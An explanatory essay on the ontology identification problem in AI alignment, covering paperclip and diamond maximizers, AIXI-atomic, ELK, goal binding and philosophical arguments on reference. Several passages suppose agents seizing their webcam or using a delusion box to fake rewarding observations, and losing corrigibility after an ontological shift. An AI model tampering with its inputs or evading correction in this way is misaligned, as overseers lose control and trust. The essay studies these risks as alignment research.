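# The Ontology Identification Problem: How to Give an Agent a Specified Ontology

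## What it means to give an agent an ontology

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary artificial agent whose only goal is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. It usually serves as a warning. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a machine far more intelligent than any human that pursues this goal until the earth, and later parts of space, consist of paperclip factories. To pursue the goal at all, however, the agent must be able to represent a paperclip. An agent's *world model* is the part that predicts what will happen, including what its own actions will cause. If the world model doesn't represent paperclips, the agent can't count them in the outcomes it predicts.

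An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of thing, properties and relations it uses to model the world. One agent might divide the world into tables, chairs and people, another into atoms and empty space, and a single agent may do both, as humans do. The *ontology identification problem* is how to get an agent to have a particular ontology, either as a whole or for certain things such as paperclips. The problem comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial agents pursue the ends their designers intend, though philosophers would recognise much of it as a question about concepts.

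The dependence of goals on ontologies is easiest to see when the goal is written mathematically. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, uses the standard device, a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome and gives higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximizer, U(w) is the number of paperclips in outcome w. For each action a, the agent adds up P(w | a) × U(w) over all the outcomes w that might follow, where P(w | a) is the probability of w given a. It then takes the action with the highest total. The world model supplies both the probabilities and the descriptions of the outcomes. If it describes every outcome as a list of particles and their positions, "the number of paperclips in w" is undefined until somebody adds a rule for which arrangements of particles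 are paperclips.

Giving a program an ontology is hardly a problem for engineers who build databases of knowledge, because they write the ontology down. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", roughly a list of the objects and relations that a program assumes to exist. If the program needs to represent genes, a programmer adds an entry for them. But the most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which learn from examples, and whatever ontology they have comes from training. One version of the paperclip story involves such an ontology. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, meant the story to describe an AI whose designers gave it a quite different goal, but whose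 internal processes settled on paperclip-like shapes. The shapes are part of that agent's ontology even though no one chose it.

### Del Rivo's three questions

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, on the University of Chicago's existential-risk website, separates three easily confused questions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that equals people across most intellectual work.) The *ontology specification problem* is how to determine what ontology a given agent has. The *ontology identification problem* is how to get an agent with a chosen ontology. The *ontology explanation problem* is what it means for an agent to have an ontology at all. The first two names are a little confusing because in ordinary English, identifying a thing means finding out what it is and specifying it means laying down what it should be, nearly the reverse of Del Rivo's usage.

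We mostly settle the specification question for other people by asking what they believe and inferring from their answers what they take to exist. Del Rivo points out that this works only if the other person is honest, has a language, and shares our ontology at least in outline. We attribute to animals whatever concepts make sense of their behaviour, but the results are ambiguous. Del Rivo wonders, for example, whether his dog has any representation of a human being at all. The designers of an artificial network can also examine its internal workings directly.

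The identification question depends on the explanation question. If having the concept of a paperclip only requires sorting paperclips from other objects, then a modest image classifier has the concept, and engineers solved this part of the problem years ago. If it also requires predicting what paperclips do, recognising one that somebody has straightened, and making plans about them, the classifier falls well short. Del Rivo concedes that he does not know what it would mean for a world model to latch onto paperclips. Any report that an experiment gave a model some concept therefore relies on an answer to the explanation question, usually an unstated one.

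### Looking for an ontology inside a network

Much of what a world model has to represent never appears in its data. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the data. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical system that predicts what a security camera will show. The system receives the camera's pictures so far and a sequence of actions that the building's defences might carry out. To predict the later pictures well, it may have variables for whether a jewel is still in the room or for the voltage on a wire. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, that must also affect the variables somehow, or the predictions would be wrong. As a first approximation, a model's ontology is its latent variables and the relations among them.

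In a neural network, these variables have no names. A network turns its input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and its *activations* are the intermediate numbers, often many thousands for a single word or image. If the network represents paperclips, some pattern in the activations should differ according to whether paperclips are present. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect such a pattern. Researchers run the network on many inputs, some with paperclips and some without, record the activations, and train the probe to distinguish the two groups. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "paperclip" when the total passes a threshold. Good performance on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, a distinction reflected in the title of *Decodability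 is Not Causality* (2026).

A probe finds only the concepts researchers thought to look for, which is a serious limitation if the network's concepts are unlike ours. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network trained to learn a large collection of patterns and rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. Researchers hope that using so few will give the patterns recognisable meanings. They then inspect the inputs that activate each pattern and try to name it. The naming still relies on human concepts, so a pattern with no human counterpart may get a misleading label or none. It is also not obvious that the method improves on ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines this question in a case study.

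### Loading, restriction, locking and goal binding

Giving an agent a chosen ontology involves at least four tasks, and an engineer could succeed at one and fail at the others. Del Rivo calls two of them loading and locking. He also describes two that he doesn't name, which we can call restriction and goal binding.

*Ontology loading* means getting an agent to represent a chosen thing or kind of thing, such as getting the paperclip maximizer to represent paperclips in its world model. The main tool designers have for present-day systems is training. For a language model, this begins with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and acquires most of what it represents. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, usually to change how the model behaves. A designer could try to load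 a concept at either stage.

*Ontology restriction* means keeping a whole domain out of an agent's ontology. The result is a *regional ontology*, which covers a single domain. Del Rivo's example is an agent whose ontology includes only fundamental physics. He argues that this would make the agent safer because, without ready concepts of belief, fear or trust, it would find it harder to model human psychology and so would be worse at manipulating people. Pretraining seems the natural stage for restriction, since designers can leave material out before the network learns from it, while by fine-tuning the network has already learned it.

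The reason is sensible, but it supports less than it may seem to. People are physical objects, and a complete physics would in principle cover everything they do. The restriction increases the computation needed to predict them. Del Rivo observes elsewhere in the essay that working out a cannonball's path takes far more computation from quantum mechanics than from classical mechanics, and predicting a conversation from particle physics would take vastly more still. But he also expects these computational demands to matter less as agents become more advanced. If so, the protection is weakest for the agents that give most cause for worry. An agent might also form psychological concepts for itself because they reduce the computation needed for prediction, in which case the restriction would not last without some form of locking.

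Leaving people out of an agent's ontology also conflicts with loading, because many of the goals people would want an agent to have are about people. Such an agent may be poor at manipulating people, but it also cannot aim at their welfare or at avoiding harm to them as people. A physics-only ontology therefore suits an agent with a narrow technical job much better than one that has to look after anybody's interests.

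*Ontology locking* means keeping an agent's ontology unchanged while it goes on learning. To explain what a lock should prevent, Del Rivo distinguishes two sorts of change. In an *ontic shift*, the agent starts or stops believing that a particular entity exists, as when someone learns that there is a dog named Fido. In an *ontological shift*, the agent changes its mind about a whole class of entities, for instance by concluding that there are no dogs. It is also an ontological shift if the agent keeps the class but radically revises its view of what the members are. His example, from the history of philosophy, is that people once thought of a thing as an essence together with its accidental features, and later as mere quantities of matter. Either sort of shift can alter what an agent does, but a goal about dogs still applies to other dogs if Fido turns out not to exist, whereas it applies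 to nothing if there are no dogs.

Del Rivo worries about *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Designers might define corrigibility in terms of human beings, and the agent might then stop believing that human beings exist. This is an example of what De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent has replaced its ontology and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. Locking would prevent the crisis, but Del Rivo leaves open whether it is possible without crippling the agent's ability to learn.

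*Goal binding* means attaching a goal to the part of a world model that represents the intended thing. Loading an ontology does not by itself bind a goal to anything in it. For example, a language model that can describe paperclips in detail has them in its ontology but has no goal of making them. Binding can also attach the goal to the wrong part of the world model. An agent whose world model contains both paperclips and pictures of paperclips might bind its goal to the pictures and print those instead of making paperclips.

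How hard it is to load or restrict an ontology depends a good deal on how learners acquire concepts. Del Rivo mentions two ways loading might be easy. According to the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the world has basic features that lead almost any learner to the same concepts. Alternatively, learning a human language may already involve learning the ontology that goes with it. In either case, an agent might acquire the concepts of people and paperclips with no special effort by its designers. But restriction should then be hard, because the agent would also acquire concepts that a designer wanted to keep out.

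Once an agent has properly learned to pick out dogs or tables, Del Rivo doubts that greater intelligence would lead it to stranger concepts, since there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. But he thinks alien concepts are very likely in theoretical physics, because human physicists have repeatedly replaced their own concepts since the ancient Greeks. This is awkward for his suggestion about a physics-only agent, which would be confined to the domain where he expects its thinking to become hardest for people to follow. One of the reasons he gives for caring about an agent's ontology is that it affects whether people can follow the agent's thinking.

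### Two other uses of the name

Other writers use "ontology identification" more narrowly. *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky's article for the online encyclopedia Arbital, is about how an agent's goal can keep referring to the same things as the agent learns and its picture of the world changes. The running example is an agent that wants diamonds and then discovers that atoms have parts. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how, given goals in some ontology and a world model, one can find the ontology of the goals in the world model. "Identification" here means locating something. The designers take the world model as given and search it for what they care about.

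Pärnpuu offers the human parallel of a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and then loses her faith. She may still want to help the poor, but she has to work out what that goal is based on in a world without God. Pärnpuu admits that the parallel is imperfect, because people generally have several motives for anything they do, while an agent may have only the goal its programmer supplied.

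In the terms above, this is goal binding with the added requirement that the binding survive an ontological shift. It is related to Del Rivo's question because a solution to either problem could partly substitute for a solution to the other. If designers could load an ontology once and lock it permanently, they would need to bind the goal only once, and if they could reliably rebind goals after every shift, they would have much less need to lock the ontology. One remedy discussed on Arbital is a case of what Del Rivo asks about, since it would limit the agent to world models in a language whose categories the designers already know how to read.

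Christiano and colleagues at ARC use "ontology identification" only for the case in which an AI predicts with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is working out the correspondence. In their simplest illustration, a person thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI has a variable for what occupies each point in space. Translating means finding the point that the diamond occupies and checking which of the person's descriptions covers it. They call a system that answers questions this way a direct translator. Other mismatches would be harder to handle. For example, an AI might forecast the course of a society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a mismatch so messy that a person would not recognise the AI's working parts as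 concepts at all.

This is closest to Del Rivo's specification question, because it takes the agent's ontology as given and tries to read it. One reason to give an agent human concepts is that people could then understand it, and a reliable translator would remove that reason. Del Rivo fears, though, that an agent might suddenly develop new concepts and break a translator that had worked until then. *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, a response to the ARC report, instead proposes making the AI use the human ontology for its predictions, which would leave the translator with much less to do. The goal is the same as ARC's, an AI that truthfully reports what it has worked out, but the method is to control which ontology the AI uses.

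## Thought experiments about agents that want diamonds

Even designers who could choose an agent's ontology and run the agent on a computer of unlimited power might be unable to give it a simple goal. The usual example comes from *Diamond maximizer*, where Yudkowsky (2015) asks alignment researchers to describe a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Diamond is easier to define precisely than paperclips, because chemistry lets us measure the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky argues that if nobody can write the program even for this goal, the difficulty of aligning AI can't come only from the complexity of human values.

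On Arbital, he separates two things the designers might not know. With an *unknown substrate*, they don't know what diamond is ultimately made of. A carbon atom has six protons, and each proton is made of quarks, but quarks might turn out to be made of something else. With an *unknown representation*, they know exactly what diamond is but can't find it inside the agent's model of the world. They are like a chemist who knows what a diamond is but can't tell which entries on a jeweller's encrypted stock list are diamonds.

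### AIXI and the programs that predict its senses

The first attempt starts from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and rewards. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and it considers every program that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions. It gives shorter programs more weight. In the formula in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

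AIXI scores a plan by adding up 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) over all these programs, where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards that q predicts over the next m steps if AIXI follows the plan. The full formula also lets later actions depend on what AIXI sees in the meantime. No computer could compute this sum, since there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that finish within time t.

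Turning AIXI into a diamond maximizer would mean replacing the rewards in the sum with the amount of diamond in the world that q describes. But q is just a program that takes in actions and outputs predictions. The designers understand the predictions, because each one stands for a bit that the webcam is about to send, but they have no general way to interpret what happens inside the program. One successful program might track every atom in the room, in a format nobody knows. Yudkowsky's more extreme example is a program that simulates a universe until a superintelligent civilisation evolves there, then uses that civilisation to predict AIXI's webcam. A rule for counting diamonds would have to locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and find a concept resembling diamond among them. Even then, the rule would work only if somebody there had worked out how much diamond AIXI's world contains.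 It is hard to see what rule could handle both programs.

Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it diamonds. The paperclip agent makes the same mistake when it prints pictures. As Hutter defined it, AIXI can only maximize a function of its own inputs, and the diamonds themselves are not inputs.

AIXI is the extreme case of an unknown representation, which limits what the argument can show. No obvious rule finds diamonds in *every* program that predicts well, but trained neural networks are a tiny and rather similar subset of those programs, and a probe that reads a concept from one network needs to work only for that network. AIXI therefore gives a reason to doubt that a universal method exists, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people can read the models they actually build.

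### AIXI-atomic

If arbitrary programs are unreadable, the designers could allow only hypotheses written in a format they choose. Yudkowsky imagines designers who know chemistry as it stood around 1900 and have never heard of nuclear physics. In their format, every atom has a record with a number for its type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to. A program can then easily count diamond by looking for type-6 records whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms. Yudkowsky calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. The designers know how its hypotheses represent atoms because they chose the format, so the only remaining problem is that the physical world may not match it.

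The designers must fix two problems before the agent can run. First, classical physics gets some everyday facts wrong, such as predicting that a hot object should give off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. The designers add special rules until their simulated universes reproduce everything they have observed. Second, a universe of atoms doesn't specify where the agent is or what it would see. So they put a single enormous computer in each simulated universe to run the agent, and supply a fixed rule that turns simulated light striking the webcam into predicted webcam data.

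AIXI-atomic gives each possible atomic universe a starting probability and revises the probabilities as real webcam data arrive. For each possible action, it runs every universe forward, counts the diamond in each, and weights the counts by the probabilities. It assumes its future self will keep choosing the same way, and takes the action with the highest expected total over some fixed period.

In the real universe, atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so this agent's webcam will eventually show it experimental results that no straightforward universe of classical atoms would produce. The agent can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer built of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world, and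 that its output controls what the webcam shows. This sounds absurd, but it is simpler than adding a special rule for every surprising experiment, because the laws of quantum mechanics take up little space in a program and the computer only has to be described once.

The agent's predictions are now excellent, but its goal no longer refers to what we call diamonds. According to its best hypothesis, our diamonds are patterns in a computer's memory, and the type-6 records for that region describe whatever carbon the computer contains. The diamond in an engagement ring therefore doesn't count toward the goal. AIXI-atomic will instead try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe where it supposes the computer to be. Yudkowsky admits that it isn't obvious what such an agent would do.

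Demski and Garrabrant give a more general reason to expect something like this. When the real world is not among an AIXI-like agent's hypotheses, the agent can still be guaranteed to predict nearly as well as any computable method, but there is no such guarantee for its estimates of latent variables, such as the number of diamonds, or of what causes what. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that an agent's world model contains the right things.

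### Believing only in atoms and caring only about atoms

We can describe AIXI-atomic's failure as having false beliefs, since it rules out the true physics from the start, or as having the wrong goal, since it wants only diamonds built from carbon atoms that have no parts. Yudkowsky argues that both descriptions imply the same behaviour, which can be shown with a little algebra.

Let p be the probability that an agent gives to all atomic universes together, and 1 − p the probability it gives to quantum ones. The value it expects from an action a is p × A(a) + (1 − p) × Q(a), where A(a) is the average value of a's results if the universe is atomic and Q(a) the average if it is quantum. An agent that believes only in atoms has p = 1, so its score for each action is A(a). A second agent is almost sure of quantum mechanics, with p = 0.001, but its utility function returns 0 for every quantum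 universe because it can't find any type-6 records there. Its score is 0.001 × A(a). Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the two agents always act alike. The second agent knows it probably lives in a quantum world, but it chooses actions only by their results in the atomic universes, to which it gives a probability of 0.1%.

This is a problem for plans to confine an agent to one physics. Restricting an agent's hypotheses also determines which worlds it cares about, even if the designer meant only to limit what it understands. AIXI-atomic in effect has a perfectly locked ontology. It never suffers an ontological crisis, because its goal has a definite value in every universe it considers. Locking does what Del Rivo intended, but the agent still optimizes for the wrong universe.

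The restriction also didn't keep the agent from predicting what lay outside its ontology, since it could represent quantum physics as something that atoms were simulating. A designer who kept human psychology out of an agent's ontology to make manipulation harder might instead get an agent that can predict people but can't care about them. This risk depends heavily on the thought experiment's assumption of unlimited computing power. A real machine could never search through universe-sized simulations to find one containing a suitable computer, and would more likely predict badly.

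Designers today would write quantum fields into the format instead of classical atoms, which would avoid this particular failure. Yudkowsky replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. If an agent works only when its designers already know the final physics, its success depends on an assumption they have no good way to check.

### The utility rebinding problem

When the agent discovers nuclei, we would like it to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and to go on making diamonds. This seems like common sense. Yudkowsky calls the task of producing this behaviour *utility rebinding*. He writes that no one had even a candidate formula for it, so he seems not to count de Blanc's earlier method for translating a utility function from one model into another.

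People do something like rebinding all the time. For example, jewellers still valued diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because everything humans value belongs to high-level models of the world, such as those containing tables and chairs, so a revolution in physics doesn't change our values. They add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens when the high-level models themselves change radically.

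People don't always adjust smoothly to a new ontology either. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who reads Democritus, learns that there are only atoms and the void, and can no longer see where love or persons fit in. On his account, the brain's built-in representation of a person triggers our feelings about people, and imagining a cloud of atoms doesn't. This reader resembles an agent that finds no value in diamonds after learning that they contain protons. I wouldn't put much weight on this as psychology, but it shows that the problem isn't unique to machines.

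A realistic diamond maximizer would also have a world model with several levels. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its goal referred to diamond at the upper level, as a hard, sparkling material, the lower levels might change without affecting the goal. But models at different levels don't correspond neatly, and they may contradict one another. Yudkowsky knew of no theory of probability for such models, even one that assumed unlimited computing power, and Demski and Garrabrant, writing four years later, still treated the relation between levels as an open problem.

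The problem can also arise without new physics. An agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds a new theory of matter, and each such improvement can break the link between its goal and its model as thoroughly as the discovery of quarks would.

### Four proposed remedies

One proposal is to choose a hypothesis space with readable structure but without a fixed physics. The designers might allow only models that describe objects, categories and causes in a known language, rather than any program. The language could still be rich enough to express an explanation for any data a computer could generate. Yudkowsky gives the simple example of a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a set of variables with rules for how each one depends on others, now or a moment earlier. In such a model, "the cause of this picture" has a meaning. The hope is that the best explanation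 of the agent's data will already include diamond as a category, say number 803,844 on a list that the designers know how to look up. But the proposal can fail as AIXI-atomic did. If the world doesn't fit naturally into the chosen language, the best hypothesis may be a network that simulates an unreadable program.

Hibbard (2012) had already designed a small agent of roughly this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent learns a model of its environment, and its utility function then searches the model for something that matches a description written in advance. Hibbard designed it to address the problem of the *delusion box*, a device Ring and Orseau proposed that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. An agent that only wants good observations will use the box, much as AIXI would show itself pictures of diamonds.

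His main example has an environment of three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step, r takes the value s had at the previous step, and v takes the value r had. The variable s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, except that on 1% of steps the result is reversed. The agent sees s and v but not r. Its goal, written before it has learned anything, is to set one of its outputs equal to whichever environment variable it can't observe.

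The agent's observations usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to produce this cycle, so the agent must infer a third. Hibbard wrote a short program to try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. Exactly one item in the learned model now fits the description "the variable that isn't observed", and the goal refers to that item. The agent also avoids the delusion box, because using it would hide s and v, and the random reversals would make the agent's guesses about r steadily worse. In a second example, where the goal concerns a variable the agent can see, the agent scores an average of 0.875 per step with the box off and 0.5 with it on.

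This is a quite convincing demonstration of goal binding, because the designers never have to say how the agent will represent r. They can instead describe r by its relation to the agent's own senses, which they do understand. Hibbard hopes to do the same for people, using names, descriptions and photographs to pick out, for example, John Smith and his state of health. He assumes a matching algorithm for this but doesn't supply one, so he leaves unsolved the part of the problem that was trivial with three variables. He also acknowledges that a description may match nothing in the model or several things at once. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case something matches later.

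The natural way to describe diamond is by its structure. A program could search the model for things that contain six of one kind of smaller thing, six of a second and six of a third, and that link to four others like themselves in a tetrahedron. The designers could rerun the search whenever the agent revised its model. But they would need to understand the model's format well enough to guess what carbon looks like in it, and a search for electrons, protons and neutrons finds nothing in a model that represents diamonds as hard, sparkling lumps. The search also depends on the designers' own chemistry being right, so it still faces the problem of the unknown substrate.

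Another idea is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever causes the ones labelled "diamond", which requires no knowledge of chemistry. But a picture has many causes, including the light that entered the camera, the stone that reflected it, and the pressure underground that formed the stone. Something has to determine which of them the label refers to, which is a version of the philosophical problem of indeterminacy of reference. More labelled examples would narrow the choice. Arbital also describes a stranger problem, Christiano's hack, which applies to an AI that can reason about distant superintelligences. These superintelligences could simulate many copies of the AI, each with the same information as the original. The AI might then conclude that the most probable cause of its pictures was one of these simulations, and whoever ran them would control its goal.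 This is very speculative, but the error has the same form as AIXI-atomic's belief in a giant computer.

Finally, the agent could ask its programmers. Yudkowsky thinks that when a description fits several things, it is better for the agent to ask than to pursue a weighted mixture of them. But the agent must be able to recognise its programmers. If it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms and now believes in quantum fields, it may fail to recognise them just when it needs to consult them. Defining them as whoever appears on a particular webcam makes the agent's goal depend on a webcam again. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same worry about an agent that has to identify humans in order to learn what they want, since with merely decent object recognition it might satisfy itself with something else. Asking works best if the agent revises its model slowly, or leaves some levels of it alone,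 so that the programmers can keep up.

### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Sometimes the agent will ask what counts as a diamond, and nothing the programmers intended will settle the question. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It is slightly heavier and forms the same chemical bonds. "Make diamonds" seemed a complete instruction before anyone knew about neutrons, but afterwards the agent has to know whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

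Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts carbon-14 diamond as diamond, because it defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The structural description in the last section, from Yudkowsky's companion article, requires six neutrons as well as six protons, so it excludes carbon-14. Both definitions fit everything that people called diamond before the question came up, and no experiment could show which is correct. But an agent following one would destroy things that an agent following the other would protect.

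This hardly matters with diamonds, but it does in Yudkowsky's parallel case of the chimpanzee. An agent cares about persons and has so far treated them as simple units that are either present or absent. It then learns that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have many of the same brain regions as humans, with a smaller frontal cortex, and on Yudkowsky's description they can plan and empathise but lack recursive language. Even if the agent knows all of this, it still has to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities. Any new definition will include chimpanzees, exclude them, or give them some intermediate standing, so a seemingly technical update decides how much they matter to the agent.

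So we can't expect a rebinding formula to always return the one right answer. Yudkowsky suggests separating out the more modest formal problem of carrying the goal over to at least the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon-12, while noticing the doubtful ones and referring them to somebody. That seems sensible to me, although noticing them may be hard for a learner whose concept already includes or excludes cases its designers never thought about.

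### Christiano's objection

In the comments on the Arbital article, Christiano objects that the difficulty in the story comes from a method no one should use. AIXI-atomic goes wrong because its designers wrote the goal directly into an ontology they had made by hand. The serious proposals he knew of specify an AI's behaviour indirectly, in terms of what it perceives. If such an AI adopted a new physics, he argues, the process that first taught it what a programmer is could teach it again. More probably, it would not need reteaching, because its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its other beliefs. Six months later, he still thought the concern was serious, and reported that Bostrom had arrived at it independently. He suggests that people are tempted to write down a definition of diamond because it is so easy to define, but that this approach won't work even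 for diamond.

I find this persuasive as an answer to the problem of the unknown substrate. Someone who learned the word "diamond" from rings, photographs and a chemistry lesson would treat the discovery of neutrons as new information about diamonds, so she wouldn't have to search the new theory for something to attach her old word to. The only reason AIXI-atomic can't do this is that its designers fixed the meaning of type 6 before it had learned anything. An agent with a learned concept would also settle the carbon-14 question, though perhaps only by generalizing one way or the other without asking anyone.

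A concept that adjusts with the agent's beliefs doesn't solve the problem of the unknown representation, because the concept is still inside a model that the designers can't read, and the goal has to attach to it rather than to a neighbouring concept. Christiano could answer that a goal defined by perceptions needs no such attachment. But if the perceptions themselves are the goal, the agent has a reason to seize the webcam. If they are only evidence about what the designers want, something must still connect the evidence to the right part of the world model. The objection depends on learning to make this connection reliably, which it may well do, but that has to be established for particular learners.

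Christiano's later work supports this. When ARC announced its report on eliciting latent knowledge, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to ontology identification. The difficulty arises in the camera-predicting system that Christiano and colleagues describe, even though nobody wrote that system's ontology by hand. This is consistent with his original comments, in which he granted that there is a real problem about getting agents to care about things in the world and complained only that diamonds were a strange way to describe it.

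## Philosophical arguments about whether concepts can be fixed from outside

Suppose an agent trained on thousands of labelled paperclips makes no mistakes when tested on thousands more. Can its designers conclude that its paperclip symbol means *paperclip*? Christiano's reply to the diamond story assumes that learning can attach a concept to the right things. Philosophers have long asked whether anything settles what a human speaker means by a word, and W. V. Quine concluded that no amount of evidence could.

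Some of the arguments are only about what a symbol stands for, and the agent behaves the same whichever answer is right. Engineers have far more reason to worry about the possibility, raised in other arguments, that an agent passes every test so far and then does something its designers never wanted.

### Quine's rabbit and Goodman's emeralds

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of the three "gavagai" means. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate the local word for "same". If she translates that word as "is part of the same rabbit as", the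 speaker's answers fit "rabbit part" as well as "rabbit". Quine's premises are that only observable behaviour is evidence of meaning, and that a translator can always make up for an odd translation of one word by adjusting others. He concludes that there is no fact about which of these things the speaker means.

An agent that counts stages of paperclips would prefer one clip that lasts ten years to five that last a year each, and a test could reveal this. If the agent prefers the five clips, anyone who still says that its symbol means *paperclip stage* must also reinterpret how it counts, until the *paperclip* and *paperclip stage* interpretations predict the same choices in every case. The designers then have no reason to care which interpretation is right. Quine's rabbit example is therefore mostly a problem for theories of meaning, though it does suggest testing more than whether the agent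 recognizes paperclips, since pictures alone can't distinguish a clip from a stage of one.

Quine's *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975) moves from words to whole theories. Two theories are empirically equivalent if they imply the same observations. For example, if we swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the result would contradict ordinary physics sentence by sentence but predict the same observations. Quine regarded this as one theory in two notations, because swapping the words back reconciles them. He also believed, more cautiously, that our whole system of the world has empirically equivalent rivals that we would see no way to reconcile with it by such rewording. If so, training an agent to predict well can't by itself give it one ontology rather than another. AIXI-atomic's belief in a giant computer shows how much this can affect what an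 agent does.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman calls something *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If observed cases support a generalization simply by fitting it, they support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". Yet the first generalization implies that any emerald not examined before that date is blue, and the second implies that it is green.

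Goodman argues that "grue" can't be dismissed as more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date, since which definition needs the date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". His own solution was to favor "green" because people have a long record of using it in successful predictions and no such record for "grue".

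Confusing "paperclip" with "paperclip until deployment, staple afterwards" is dangerous because the two concepts agree on every training label but would lead an agent to build quite different factories. On Goodman's view, loading a concept depends on the learner's starting biases as well as its examples. A new network has no record of past predictions, but one that learns from human text gets a great deal of evidence about which properties people have found worth projecting to new cases. This favours loading concepts through pretraining on text over using labelled pictures alone.

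### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Hilary Putnam's argument applies to every word at once. In logic, a *model* of a theory is a collection of objects with an interpretation that assigns objects to the theory's names and sets of objects to its predicates, so that all its sentences are true. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) assumes that, unless the mind has mysterious powers of grasping its objects, only two requirements could fix the intended interpretation. The theory must agree with observation, and it must be one that rational inquirers would accept. He then uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has a model (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*).

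An ideal theory that passes every observational test is consistent, so it has a model. Putnam shows how to replace the parts of the model that correspond to observable things with those things themselves. The resulting interpretation makes the theory true and matches every observation, whatever the unobserved world is like. Countless other interpretations do the same, so nothing seems to determine what "electron" refers to. If we observe only our own sensations, the same is true of "cat" and "dog".

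A simpler version, which PhilPapers summarises, rearranges the objects, so that "cat" might apply to cherries. Let I(a) be the object that a name a refers to, and I(F) the set of objects that a predicate F applies to. "a is F" is true when I(a) belongs to I(F). Any one-to-one rearrangement π of all the objects in the world gives a new interpretation, in which a refers to π(I(a)) and F applies to exactly the objects π(x) for x in I(F). The new referent belongs to the new set exactly when the old one belonged to the old set, so every sentence keeps its truth value. If π exchanges paperclips and cherries, "paperclips are steel" is about cherries and is still true, because "steel" now applies to the objects that π pairs with steel things, including the cherries.

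Putnam took the argument to refute the view that even an ideal theory could be false, not to show that we might be talking about cherries. He proposed understanding truth in terms of verification. He also applied the argument to psychologists' picture of the brain as a computer with its own internal language. The program for using that language refers only to what is inside the computer, so he asked how the language's symbols come to stand for anything outside.

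This argument hardly matters for an agent's conduct. A paperclip maximizer fills the world with paperclips whether we interpret its symbol as referring to paperclips or to cherries. The argument matters much more when people have to build the interpretation and rely on it.

### A translator that makes its teacher right

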